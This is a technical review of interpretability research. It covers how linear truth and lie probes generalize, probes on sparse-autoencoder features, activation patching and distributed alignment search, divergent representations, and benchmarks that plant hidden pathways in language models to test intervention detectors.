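Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one worked well on the other four. They also tested two kinds of lying. In the sycophantic set, the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie. The table gives AUROC scores from both papers. The scores from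 Poulis and colleagues are for layer 25.

| Source | Training data | Score on the same kind | Shifted data | Score on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | One-step arithmetic | high | Plain, negated and paired city facts | 0.96 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Counting over two cities | near 1 | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Ying and colleagues | One of the five kinds of truth | above 0.95 | Either kind of lying | about 0.55 |
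| Ying and colleagues | Expectation-inverted lying | above 0.95 | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

The probe trained on sums transferred surprisingly well to geography, and its score rose to 1.0 when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. By contrast, a probe trained on statements that count over two cities did little better than chance on statements about five. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was present, but not along the direction the two-city probe had found. Poulis and colleagues suggest that with only two cities, the model can compare two facts without counting. They also acknowledge that the harder statements are longer, so length could explain part of the difference.

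The format of the prompt also affects probes. Adding the question about correctness made the probe directions for simple facts nearly perpendicular to those found without it, and probes trained without the question did much worse at some layers. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that, in medical question answering, changing the register left the truth direction mostly intact. Moving between two collections of exam questions disrupted it far more, even though the task stayed the same.

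True statements count as lies in the expectation-inverted set, so a perfect detector of factual truth should score 0 on it. This makes the results on that set hard to interpret as a failure to detect truth. The reversed labels could partly explain the score of 0.28 in the other direction. Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the sets together. It did well on each, which they take as evidence for a general truth direction. But a probe that matches the reversed labels too must be tracking something closer to honesty, or to what the user expects.

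Probes trained on other kinds of truth fail more clearly on sycophantic answers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after it. In the smaller Llama-8B, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Chat training can therefore weaken transfer that worked moderately well in the base model.

### When perpendicular probes agree

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes generally transfer poorly between tasks, and concluded that different tasks occupy perpendicular subspaces. Perpendicular probes alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. In the toy example, the probes with $t=1$ and $t=0$ have perpendicular weights, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, yet they agree on every training example.

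Ying and colleagues used a similarity measure that accounts for how the activations vary:

$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For the two toy probes it is 1 on text where $a=b$ and −1 on text where $a=-b$. Across their pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. Their activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mostly along fewer than 100, so two probes could differ a lot in directions that hardly affect their scores.

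The formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the 98% less impressive. If probe B was trained on that kind of data and classifies it almost perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate with B's must do well too. Training B also requires labelled examples of the new kind of text, so researchers can use the measure to explain a failure but not to predict one.

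### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that reconstructs each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. If the features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them might avoid shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, eight of which had shifted test data, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Under these shifts, probes on SAE features often did worse than probes on the raw activations.

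One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French translations. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so the problem in this case was that the feature detected a narrower concept than its label suggested. Probes on raw activations can do better across languages, as Wang and colleagues' English-trained grammar probe did on Swedish. Removing features that seemed irrelevant to the task improved results on shifted data by 0.024 in one case and 0.052 in another, much less than the shift had lowered them.

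Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful requests. They tested the probes on new prompts from other datasets, including harmless requests that looked harmful and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), which were absent from the training data. Probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect on familiar and new prompts. Probes on about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

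This is one of the strongest positive results for linear probes, but it may have depended partly on the SAE. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a closing bracket, and removed those differences. Otherwise, the raw probe might have learned the formatting. The poor results for sparse probes don't show that the SAE was at fault, because harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model.

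*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports less one-sided results for probes trained to detect whether a passage contains the answer to a question. On the training dataset, SQuAD, the raw probe was about 90% accurate and the best single SAE features about 80%. Both did well on equations with missing variables. On questions that require knowing who a celebrity is, the raw probe did badly and a few SAE features did well. Good features existed for several of the other datasets, but the search on SQuAD hadn't selected them. More sparsity doesn't solve the two-coordinate problem if good and bad features perform equally well on the training data.

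Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a linear probe may fit the combinations of concepts in its training data and then fail on new ones. This can happen when a network packs more concepts into an activation than the activation has dimensions, because a boundary that is straight in terms of the concepts can then become curved in the activations. They simulated this by withholding some combinations from the training data. Sparse coding, which searches for a small set of concepts that reproduces each activation, was 92% accurate on the withheld combinations when there were at most 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. SAE features gave no consistent advantage over raw activations.

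With thousands of concepts, sparse coding failed to learn a good dictionary and fell behind the linear probe. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.79%, the raw probe 95.62% and the SAE 94.63%, but these tests had no distribution shift. The argument gives a plausible reason for linear probes to fail on new combinations, but the language-model results don't show that they do. Outside language, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAE features generalised better than the original image embeddings.

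### Choosing better training and test data

Varied training data help if they include examples where the confounded features differ. In the toy example, a few examples with $b=-a$ rule out every $t$ of one half or less for a probe that must classify all its training data correctly. The combined number comparisons had this effect in practice. According to Poulis and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that truth probes trained on a single task failed on others, while training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. But if a third coordinate agrees with $a$ in all of these datasets, a probe can still rely on that coordinate instead of $a$.

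A contrast pair is two texts that differ as little as possible except in the property of interest. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels whatever the texts share. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Spain" share a topic, so the subtraction mostly removes it. However, the statements differ both in truth and in whether the city matches the country, so a probe could still learn either. Negating both statements would separate these properties, because the true statement would then be "The city of Paris is not in Spain", where the city and country don't match. Ying and colleagues built their sycophancy data from pairs with the same question and user biography, which prevents a probe from relying on either. The user's preferred answer and the model's reply still differ within each pair.

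The toy probes all score 100% on the original source, so only testing on data from a different source can distinguish them. Smith and colleagues ran this kind of test by reserving whole jailbreak methods for it. Reserved data provide a weaker test if researchers also use them to make choices. For example, Ying and colleagues chose their layer and type of probe by performance across the five kinds of truth, so the good transfer among those five may be slightly overstated. The poor result on sycophancy doesn't have this problem, because they didn't use that set to choose.

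An abstention rule would withhold the probe's answer when an activation looks unfamiliar. This works perfectly in the toy example, where the training activations all lie on the line $a=b$ and the rule can reject any point off it. Real activations are harder to judge. Poulis and colleagues had 1,116 training statements and 4,096 dimensions, so the centred training activations vary along at most 1,115 directions. That leaves at least 2,981 directions in which even an ordinary new statement can differ from all of them. A strict rule would reject almost everything, and a loose one might accept the negated statements that the early-layer probes got wrong. An abstention rule could also reject the Spanish translations on which the number probes were 97% accurate, because a probe can classify unfamiliar activations correctly. A fair test would measure the share of examples rejected, the accuracy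 on the rest, and whether the probe had a higher error rate on the rejected examples.

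## Replacing activations inside a network

A probe can't show whether later layers use the information it reads, so researchers test this by overwriting activations and observing the output. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on another text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

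Both sentences are ordinary, and so is the stored activation on its own, but combining them can still put the network in an abnormal state. The other components keep their Colosseum activations, so the later layers receive a combination that neither sentence produces, and perhaps no sentence does. Many methods change only part of an activation, and then even that activation alone may be one that no text would produce.

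### Changing part of an activation

An activation usually contains information about many things, and researchers often want to change just one. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for the part that stores a chosen variable, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. It multiplies the activation by an invertible matrix $W$, swaps some of the resulting coordinates with those from another run, and transforms the result back:

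$$\hat h=W^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,W h^{\text{trg}}+D\,W h^{\text{src}}\big]$$

Here $h^{\text{trg}}$ is the activation to edit and $h^{\text{src}}$ supplies the new value. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones at the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. If $W$ is a rotation and the variable takes up a single direction, given by a vector $v$ of length one, the formula becomes

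$$\hat h=h^{\text{trg}}+\big(v\cdot h^{\text{src}}-v\cdot h^{\text{trg}}\big)\,v$$

To train $W$, researchers work out what the model should answer if only the chosen variable had changed, then adjust $W$ to make that answer more probable while keeping the model's weights fixed. This training rewards any $\hat h$ that leads to the expected answer, whether or not it resembles an activation that some text would produce. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test cases in which the model gives the expected answer.

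Mean-difference patching is simpler. Researchers average the activations for two classes of input, A and B, and add the difference between the averages to an activation from class B. They can also replace an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, then run the rest of the model. The reconstruction is never exact, so this changes the activation even if they don't edit the features. Some researchers also rescale individual features. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

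Grant and colleagues asked how often such edits create divergent representations, which are activations outside the distribution that natural inputs produce. They also asked when this divergence undermines the conclusions drawn from the edits.

### Coordinates from two points in a disc

They first prove that divergence is hard to avoid when someone swaps single coordinates. Suppose the activations for one class have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take two of them, $c+u$ and $c+v$, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The patched point is $c+(u_1,v_2)$, and its distance from the centre is

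$$\sqrt{u_1^2+v_2^2}$$

Let $u=(r,0)$ and $v=(0,r)$. Both original points lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched point is $c+(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt2$ from the center $c$, about 41% farther than the edge.

The proof shows only that some pairs leave the disc. If we draw both points uniformly at random from the disc, the patched point lands outside with probability $\tfrac12-4/\pi^2$, or about 9.5%. The problem is much worse when the coordinates depend strongly on each other. In the toy example for linear probes, all the training activations lay on the line $a=b$, so changing $a$ while keeping $b$ would always move the activation off the line.

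A set contains the result of every such swap only if each value of one coordinate occurs with every combination of the others. Among convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes has this property. The theorem by Grant and colleagues also allows some sets that are not convex, such as the four corners of an axis-aligned square on their own, although they describe the box as the one exception among all shapes.

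The relevant axes are the ones along which the researcher swaps values. DAS could therefore avoid the problem if it found a rotation in which the variables vary freely and independently. This condition is hard to meet because variables in real text are often correlated. The proof also treats natural activations as a set with a sharp boundary, so it does not count patched activations that lie inside the set but almost never occur.

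### Measuring divergence

Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three methods. For mean-difference patching, they repeated an earlier experiment on how models track which attribute belongs to which entity, using 100 contexts and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For sparse autoencoders, they compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with natural activations. For DAS, they used Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to swap, and took 1,000 edited activations from a 7-billion-parameter model.

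Their main measure was the earth mover's distance. For two samples of $N$ activations each, it is the average distance that the points in one sample must travel to match the other, under the cheapest pairing $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{EMD}=\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|h_i-\hat h_{\pi(i)}\big\|$$

Two samples of natural activations differ somewhat by chance, so Grant and colleagues used the distance between two natural samples as a baseline. The distance from natural to edited activations was above this baseline for all three methods.

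This is good evidence that divergence is common, since the methods have little in common beyond editing activations. But the distance is an average, so very different changes can produce the same value. Moving every activation by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1, and so does moving only one in a hundred by 10. The distance also doesn't show whether the model responds to the displacement. Grant and colleagues therefore warn that their results alone do not invalidate any of the three methods.

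### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some displacements have no effect on what follows. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, then adding any vector $v$ with $Wv=0$ leaves the result unchanged. These vectors form the null space of $W$. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any function $\psi$, such as all the remaining layers of a network, and define its behavioural null space over a set of activations $X$ as

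$$\mathcal N(\psi,X)=\{v:\ \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for all }x\in X\}$$

They regard divergence within this space as harmless to many claims about what $\psi$ computes. Their example has two variables, $a$ and $b$, that rise and fall together, and a later computation that depends on $b$ only through its sign. Suppose the natural activations are $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$. Copying $b$ from $(1,1)$ into $(3,3)$ gives $(3,1)$, which no input produces. But $b$ is still positive, so the output stays the same, and the patch isn't misleading about what $b$ does.

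The formal definition is stricter than this example needs. The patch adds $(0,-2)$, which is harmless at $(3,3)$ but would turn $(1,1)$ into $(1,-1)$ and reverse the sign of $b$. The shift is therefore in the null space only if $X$ excludes $(1,1)$. Grant and colleagues accept that the null space does not contain every harmless divergence.

They call a divergence pernicious when it switches on a hidden pathway, a computation that stays inactive on natural inputs, or when it prepares a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. Their example is a small network with four inputs and three hidden units:

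$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unit 1}&=\max(0,\;0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)\\
\text{unit 2}&=\max(0,\;h_2-0.5)\\
\text{unit 3}&=\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The score is the sum of the three units, and a score above zero means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$, and mean-difference patching adds it to the activations of class B.

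| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the answer to A in both cases, so it succeeds completely if judged by the output alone. For $(0,0,1,0)$, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations, so the network never recognises class A this way on natural inputs. For $(0,0,1,1)$, the answer changes through unit 1, which also responds to a natural member of class A. Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch works only through the hidden pathway, but this is true only of the first case.

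They support their conclusion by moving each patched activation to the nearest mixture of the two class A activations, after which the network no longer answers A. This check is weaker than it seems because it also cancels the change that came through unit 1. Both patched activations move to the midpoint $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, the only mixture of the two class A activations with a score of zero. The midpoint is not a natural activation either, so moving an edited activation towards the middle of its class does not guarantee a natural one.

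A hidden pathway can also change behaviour later. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a value that depends on the context to the network. After patching, $(0,0,1,0)$ still gives A when the context value is below 0.75, but gives C above that. On natural activations, the network cannot output C until the value exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tried only contexts with low values would find nothing wrong, and checking every context is impossible for a real language model.

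### Harm depends on the claim

The experiment supports the claim that adding the mean difference makes this network answer A, whichever unit is responsible. This may be enough for a researcher who only wants to control the output. However, the result for $(0,0,1,0)$ is misleading if it is used as evidence that the network normally distinguishes A from B in this way.

Adding a vector $v$ from the null space of $W$ leaves the layer's total output unchanged, because $Wv=0$, but it can still change the individual products of weights and activations that make up the total. A claim about one of those products could then be wrong. But a researcher who wants to show that a direction has no effect has to move activations along it, which may require divergence. Grant and colleagues argue for these reasons that nobody can list the harmless divergences without first specifying the claim.

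### A patch through a dormant direction

Makelov and colleagues had already built a clear example of a patch that gives the right answer through a route the network does not normally use. Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units with the values $(x,0,x)$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output is always $x$. Unit 1 varies with the input but does not affect the output. Unit 2 can affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input. The network therefore carries $x$ to the output only through unit 3.

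Now run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5.

| What the patch changes | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ works because unit 1 differs between the two runs, and the patch spreads that difference over units 1 and 2, activating unit 2, which is otherwise dormant. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that units 1 and 2 carry the number, although unit 3 carries it.

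Both patched states are divergent, since natural inputs always give units 1 and 3 the same value and leave unit 2 at zero. Both also differ from $(5,0,5)$, the natural state for an input of 5, by a vector in the null space of the output weights, so both are harmless to a claim about the output as a whole. The difference between them matters only for claims about which units produce the output, and the later dispute was largely about whether such claims are meaningful.

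Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 keeps track of whether the name that appears only once comes first or second. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this information in the MLP at layer 8, which the earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. They also used it on the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, just after layer 8. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the difference between the two names' scores. A reduction above 100% means that on average the model prefers the wrong name, which is the aim of the patch.

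| What the patch changes | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Share of answers flipped by the DAS direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is the null space of the matrix that produces the layer's output. This matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. If the direction carries information that the layer passes on, removing its component in the null space should make little difference, but doing so eliminated most of the effect. Replacing the entire MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from everything that follows, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part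 that the three most relevant attention heads cannot read. Most of the effect remained.

Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common. When one component writes a feature into the residual stream and a later one reads it, an MLP between them also receives the feature, and some of the resulting variation falls into the MLP's large null space. The MLP also has directions that can push the output the right way, even if they hardly vary on the task. DAS can combine the two kinds of direction. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the layer has learned. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream and checking the result in other ways.

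### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions will be common in MLPs between two communicating components, but object to calling them illusions. They see no reason why the variation that inputs cause should lie entirely outside the null space of later weights, so they think a good explanation may include directions that lie partly in it.

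Wu and colleagues use the toy network to argue that the null-space test would reject even unit 3. Removing the null-space part of unit 3's direction leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 along this vector gives 1.8, so only 20% of the original change remains. However, Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a vector of length one, and this vector is shorter. Patching along the rescaled vector gives 5 again, so the whole effect survives. Wu and colleagues incorrectly say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger.

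The test still fails on the toy network, but now because the output is a single number. Once the null-space part is removed, every direction that affects the output lies along the same line. After rescaling, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also gives 5, so the test cannot distinguish it from unit 3. This problem is much less serious in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain after the null space is removed.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers, while some of their own work with DAS reaches accuracies around 85%. They point out that the preference for a name can fall by half without changing any answer, for example if its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This criticism of the measure is fair, but GPT-2's preferences were far stronger than in this example. The average score difference was about 3.5, which corresponds to odds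 of 33 to 1, and reducing it by 46.7% would leave odds of roughly 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

Their experiments on factual recall are easier to criticise. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so each direction may have learned only to produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

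The two groups mostly agree on the measurements on names but disagree about what counts as the model's mechanism. When Wu and colleagues repeated the measurements, the DAS direction flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues concede that a rotation of the toy network's hidden units would make $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ look like the natural direction for carrying the number. They also consider whether GPT-2's MLP contains two meaningful directions whose effects cancel, and whether the patch separates them. They think this unlikely, partly because the misleading directions also appear when the weights are random.

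I find this convincing for GPT-2's MLP, because replacing the whole activation did not move the model towards the wrong name. But the experiments do not show how many published DAS results depend on dormant directions. Wu and colleagues also write that interchange interventions "by construction" stay among the activations that inputs can produce. This is false even for the patch on unit 3, since no input gives $(1,0,5)$. Grant and colleagues, who share a co-author with the reply, observe that a dormant direction does not vary across natural inputs, so any movement along it is divergence by definition.

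### Training patches to stay closer to natural activations

Some researchers try to keep edited activations natural by choosing better ablation values, which stand in for a removed activation, or by steering along curves. Grant and colleagues changed the training objective of DAS instead. For each patch, they look for natural activations that already have the combination of variable values the patch should create. If the patch should produce an activation with the first variable from one text and the second from another, they find texts where the two values occur together. The average of those activations is the counterfactual latent vector, $h_{\text{CL}}$. The counterfactual latent loss, which Grant had introduced in earlier work, penalises distance from it:

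$$\mathcal L_{\text{CL}}=\frac12\|\hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\|^2-\frac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{\text{CL}}\|}$$

The second term favors vectors that point in the same direction. The full objective is $\mathcal L_{\text{DAS}}+\epsilon\,\mathcal L_{\text{CL}}$, where $\epsilon$ is the weight of the new loss.

In the 7-billion-parameter DAS experiment, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the earth mover's distance while the interchange intervention accuracy stayed the same or perhaps improved slightly. This suggests that several versions of $W$ can produce the right answers about equally well, and that the new loss favours one whose patches look more natural. But Grant and colleagues did not test whether the remaining patches still used hidden pathways.

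The method also needs examples of the right combinations. The variables in this experiment were continuous, so exact matches were rare in the data, and Grant and colleagues had to generate a suitable text for every patch. When $h_{\text{CL}}$ is the average of several natural activations, it may be unnatural. In the network with three hidden units, the average for class A is the midpoint with a score of zero, so an edited activation could match it exactly and still not make the network answer A.

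For a more controlled test, they simulated activations for ten classes. Two coordinates determined the class, and another 16 contained noise. They trained a small network to classify these activations, then compared ordinary DAS with a modified version of the new loss. This modified loss replaces the usual DAS objective and applies only to the coordinates that store the variables.

| Training objective | Earth mover's distance on the two relevant coordinates | Interchange intervention accuracy |
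|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DAS | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Modified counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The distance fell by nearly 80%, while accuracy was already almost perfect. To see whether the smaller distance helped in practice, they trained $W$ on four closely spaced classes and tested it on four widely spaced ones, then did the reverse. The modified loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance in training was associated with lower accuracy on the other group and explained 73% of the variation in that accuracy. On the fitted line, a 0.1 increase in distance corresponds to a drop of about 3.4 points in accuracy.

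The correlation is weaker evidence than 30 independent runs would provide. The runs combine three training objectives, two groups of classes and five random seeds, so differences between the objectives could explain much of the pattern. One objective might both reduce divergence and improve transfer, without the lower divergence causing the better transfer. The simulated activations are also far simpler than those of a language model.

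Grant and colleagues write that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not guarantee that they are gone. Their loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and they tested the modified version only in simple simulations. They recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null space and repeat their interventions in different contexts. They also say they have no principled way to tell which divergences are harmful to a given claim. Liu and Chen (2026) later tested several detectors for this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*.

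## Hidden pathways planted to test interventions

To score a detector, researchers need interventions whose true mechanism they already know, and ordinary networks provide none. Liu and Chen therefore built hidden pathways into four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They intervened on the altered models, then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions stopped working.

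### How the pathways work

The two main tasks use short templates. For subject–verb agreement, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". For pronouns, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Each prompt has a partner that differs only in the subject's number or gender. The margin is one answer's score minus the other's. An intervention uses information from the partner prompt to change the residual stream at one layer and one token. It succeeds if the model switches to the partner's answer.

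A planted unit sits in an MLP two or four layers after the edit. Let $x$ be the input to that MLP at the last token, and $u$ a fixed direction. The unit computes

$$a(x)=\max(0,\;u\cdot x-b),\qquad b=\max_{x'\in\mathcal D}u\cdot x'+\delta$$

where $\mathcal D$ contains all the benchmark prompts and $\delta$ is a small positive number. No benchmark prompt reaches the threshold $b$, so the unit outputs exactly zero on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes $u\cdot x$ above $b$ switches the unit on. In most configurations, exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation of the natural variation moves the margin by about 3.

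Each altered model has 24 such units. Half of them read directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit can trigger them by going too far in a natural direction. The other half read directions in which natural activations hardly vary, like the dormant direction in the example by Makelov and colleagues. The pathways come in four families, which differ in where the units send their output:

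- Silent: the units write directly to the token scores.
- Hijack: they drive one existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
- Distributed: they spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: they spread a stronger drive over 128 existing neurons, but clip each one so that it never leaves its natural range. Only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen run each intervention with the pathways on and off, and label it by comparing the two margins. Suppose the margin is 2 in favour of "she" with the pathways on, and 1 in favour of "he" with them off. The intervention succeeded only because of the pathways, so Liu and Chen count it as a wrong-mechanism success. If the margin with the pathways off were instead 0.5 in favour of "she", the intervention would have succeeded without them. It would still be "pathway-dominated", meaning that the pathways supply more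 than half of the margin.

The experiments covered 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, edited layer and pathway family. More than a quarter of these had no planted pathways and served for comparison. The interventions included full activation patches, mean-difference patches multiplied by up to 5, and several versions of DAS, the method that learns which direction to swap.

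### Distance at the edited activation

An obvious way to detect a bad intervention is to measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural activation and a local-PCA distance, which Grant and colleagues had also used. For each natural activation $x_i$, the local-PCA method takes its nearest neighbours and fits a flat surface that captures 95% of their variation. If $P_i$ is the projection onto the directions of that surface, the distance of an edited activation $\hat h$ is

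$$\min_i\big\|(I-P_i)(\hat h-x_i)\big\|$$

They scored each distance by AUROC (0.5 is chance), with wrong-mechanism successes as the positive cases and successes that survive without the pathways as the negative cases. A score below 0.5 means wrong-mechanism successes tend to lie closer to natural activations than the other successes do.

On the pronoun task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and family, and on agreement neither scored above 0.62. So a researcher who accepted interventions because the edited activation looked natural would often keep the wrong ones.

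Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. This fits the results for all interventions, including failures, where the same two distances scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at detecting pathway-dominated cases because large edits are more likely to trigger a pathway. The scores below 0.5 may also depend on the mix of interventions. Multiplying a mean difference by 5 can produce a genuine success very far from natural activations, and a benchmark with fewer such edits might give scores closer to 0.5, which would still make distance uninformative.

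Measuring activations only at the edited site is not enough to establish that an intervention keeps the model on distribution. Even a full activation patch, which inserts an activation that is natural on its own, can give later layers a combination of activations that no prompt produces.

Two more elaborate measures gave inconsistent results. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for natural activations varying more in some directions than others, scored between 0.28 and 0.82. An algorithm by Grant and colleagues isolates the unnatural part of an edit, adds it to natural activations and measures how much the output changes. It scored between 0.23 and 0.87.

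### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen propose a different test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), which examines what happens after the edit. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the lowest and highest 0.1% of values.
2. Run the intervention and note its answer and margin $m$.
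3. Run it again, forcing every later neuron to stay within its natural range for that answer. Clamp one layer at a time, so that each layer receives the clamped output of the layers before it. Call the new margin $m_{\text{clamped}}$.
4. Calculate how much of the decision disappeared:

$$\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(m)\,(m-m_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural margin}}$$

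The median is that of the natural margins' absolute values. If it is 4, and clamping turns a margin of 3 for "she" into a margin of 1 for "he", HPC is $(3+1)/4=1$. An edit that has no effect on later layers has an HPC of zero, however far it moves the activation. The calculation requires natural prompts but no labels for the interventions.

The three-unit network by Grant and colleagues illustrates the test. Natural members of class A give its units the values $(0.25,0,0)$ or $(0,0.5,0)$, so the natural range of unit 3 contains only zero. One of their patches produced $(0,0,0.5)$. Clamping returns unit 3 to zero, which removes the whole decision. The other patch produced $(0.25,0,0)$, which clamping leaves unchanged. HPC thus distinguishes the patch that used the hidden pathway from the one that used a normal unit, although both gave the answer A.

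The same network also shows a case that HPC misses. In the state $(0.25,0.5,0)$, every unit is within its natural range, so clamping changes nothing and HPC is zero. But no natural member of class A activates units 1 and 2 together. Liu and Chen designed the in-range family to test this weakness. They also tried a version of HPC that first moves each later layer's activation to the closest point on a flat surface fitted to the 30 most similar natural activations with the same answer. This can remove an unnatural combination even when each value is within its natural range.

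The table gives AUROC among successful interventions. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed families, where at least one unit leaves its natural range.

| Model and task | Local-PCA distance, visible | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
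| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

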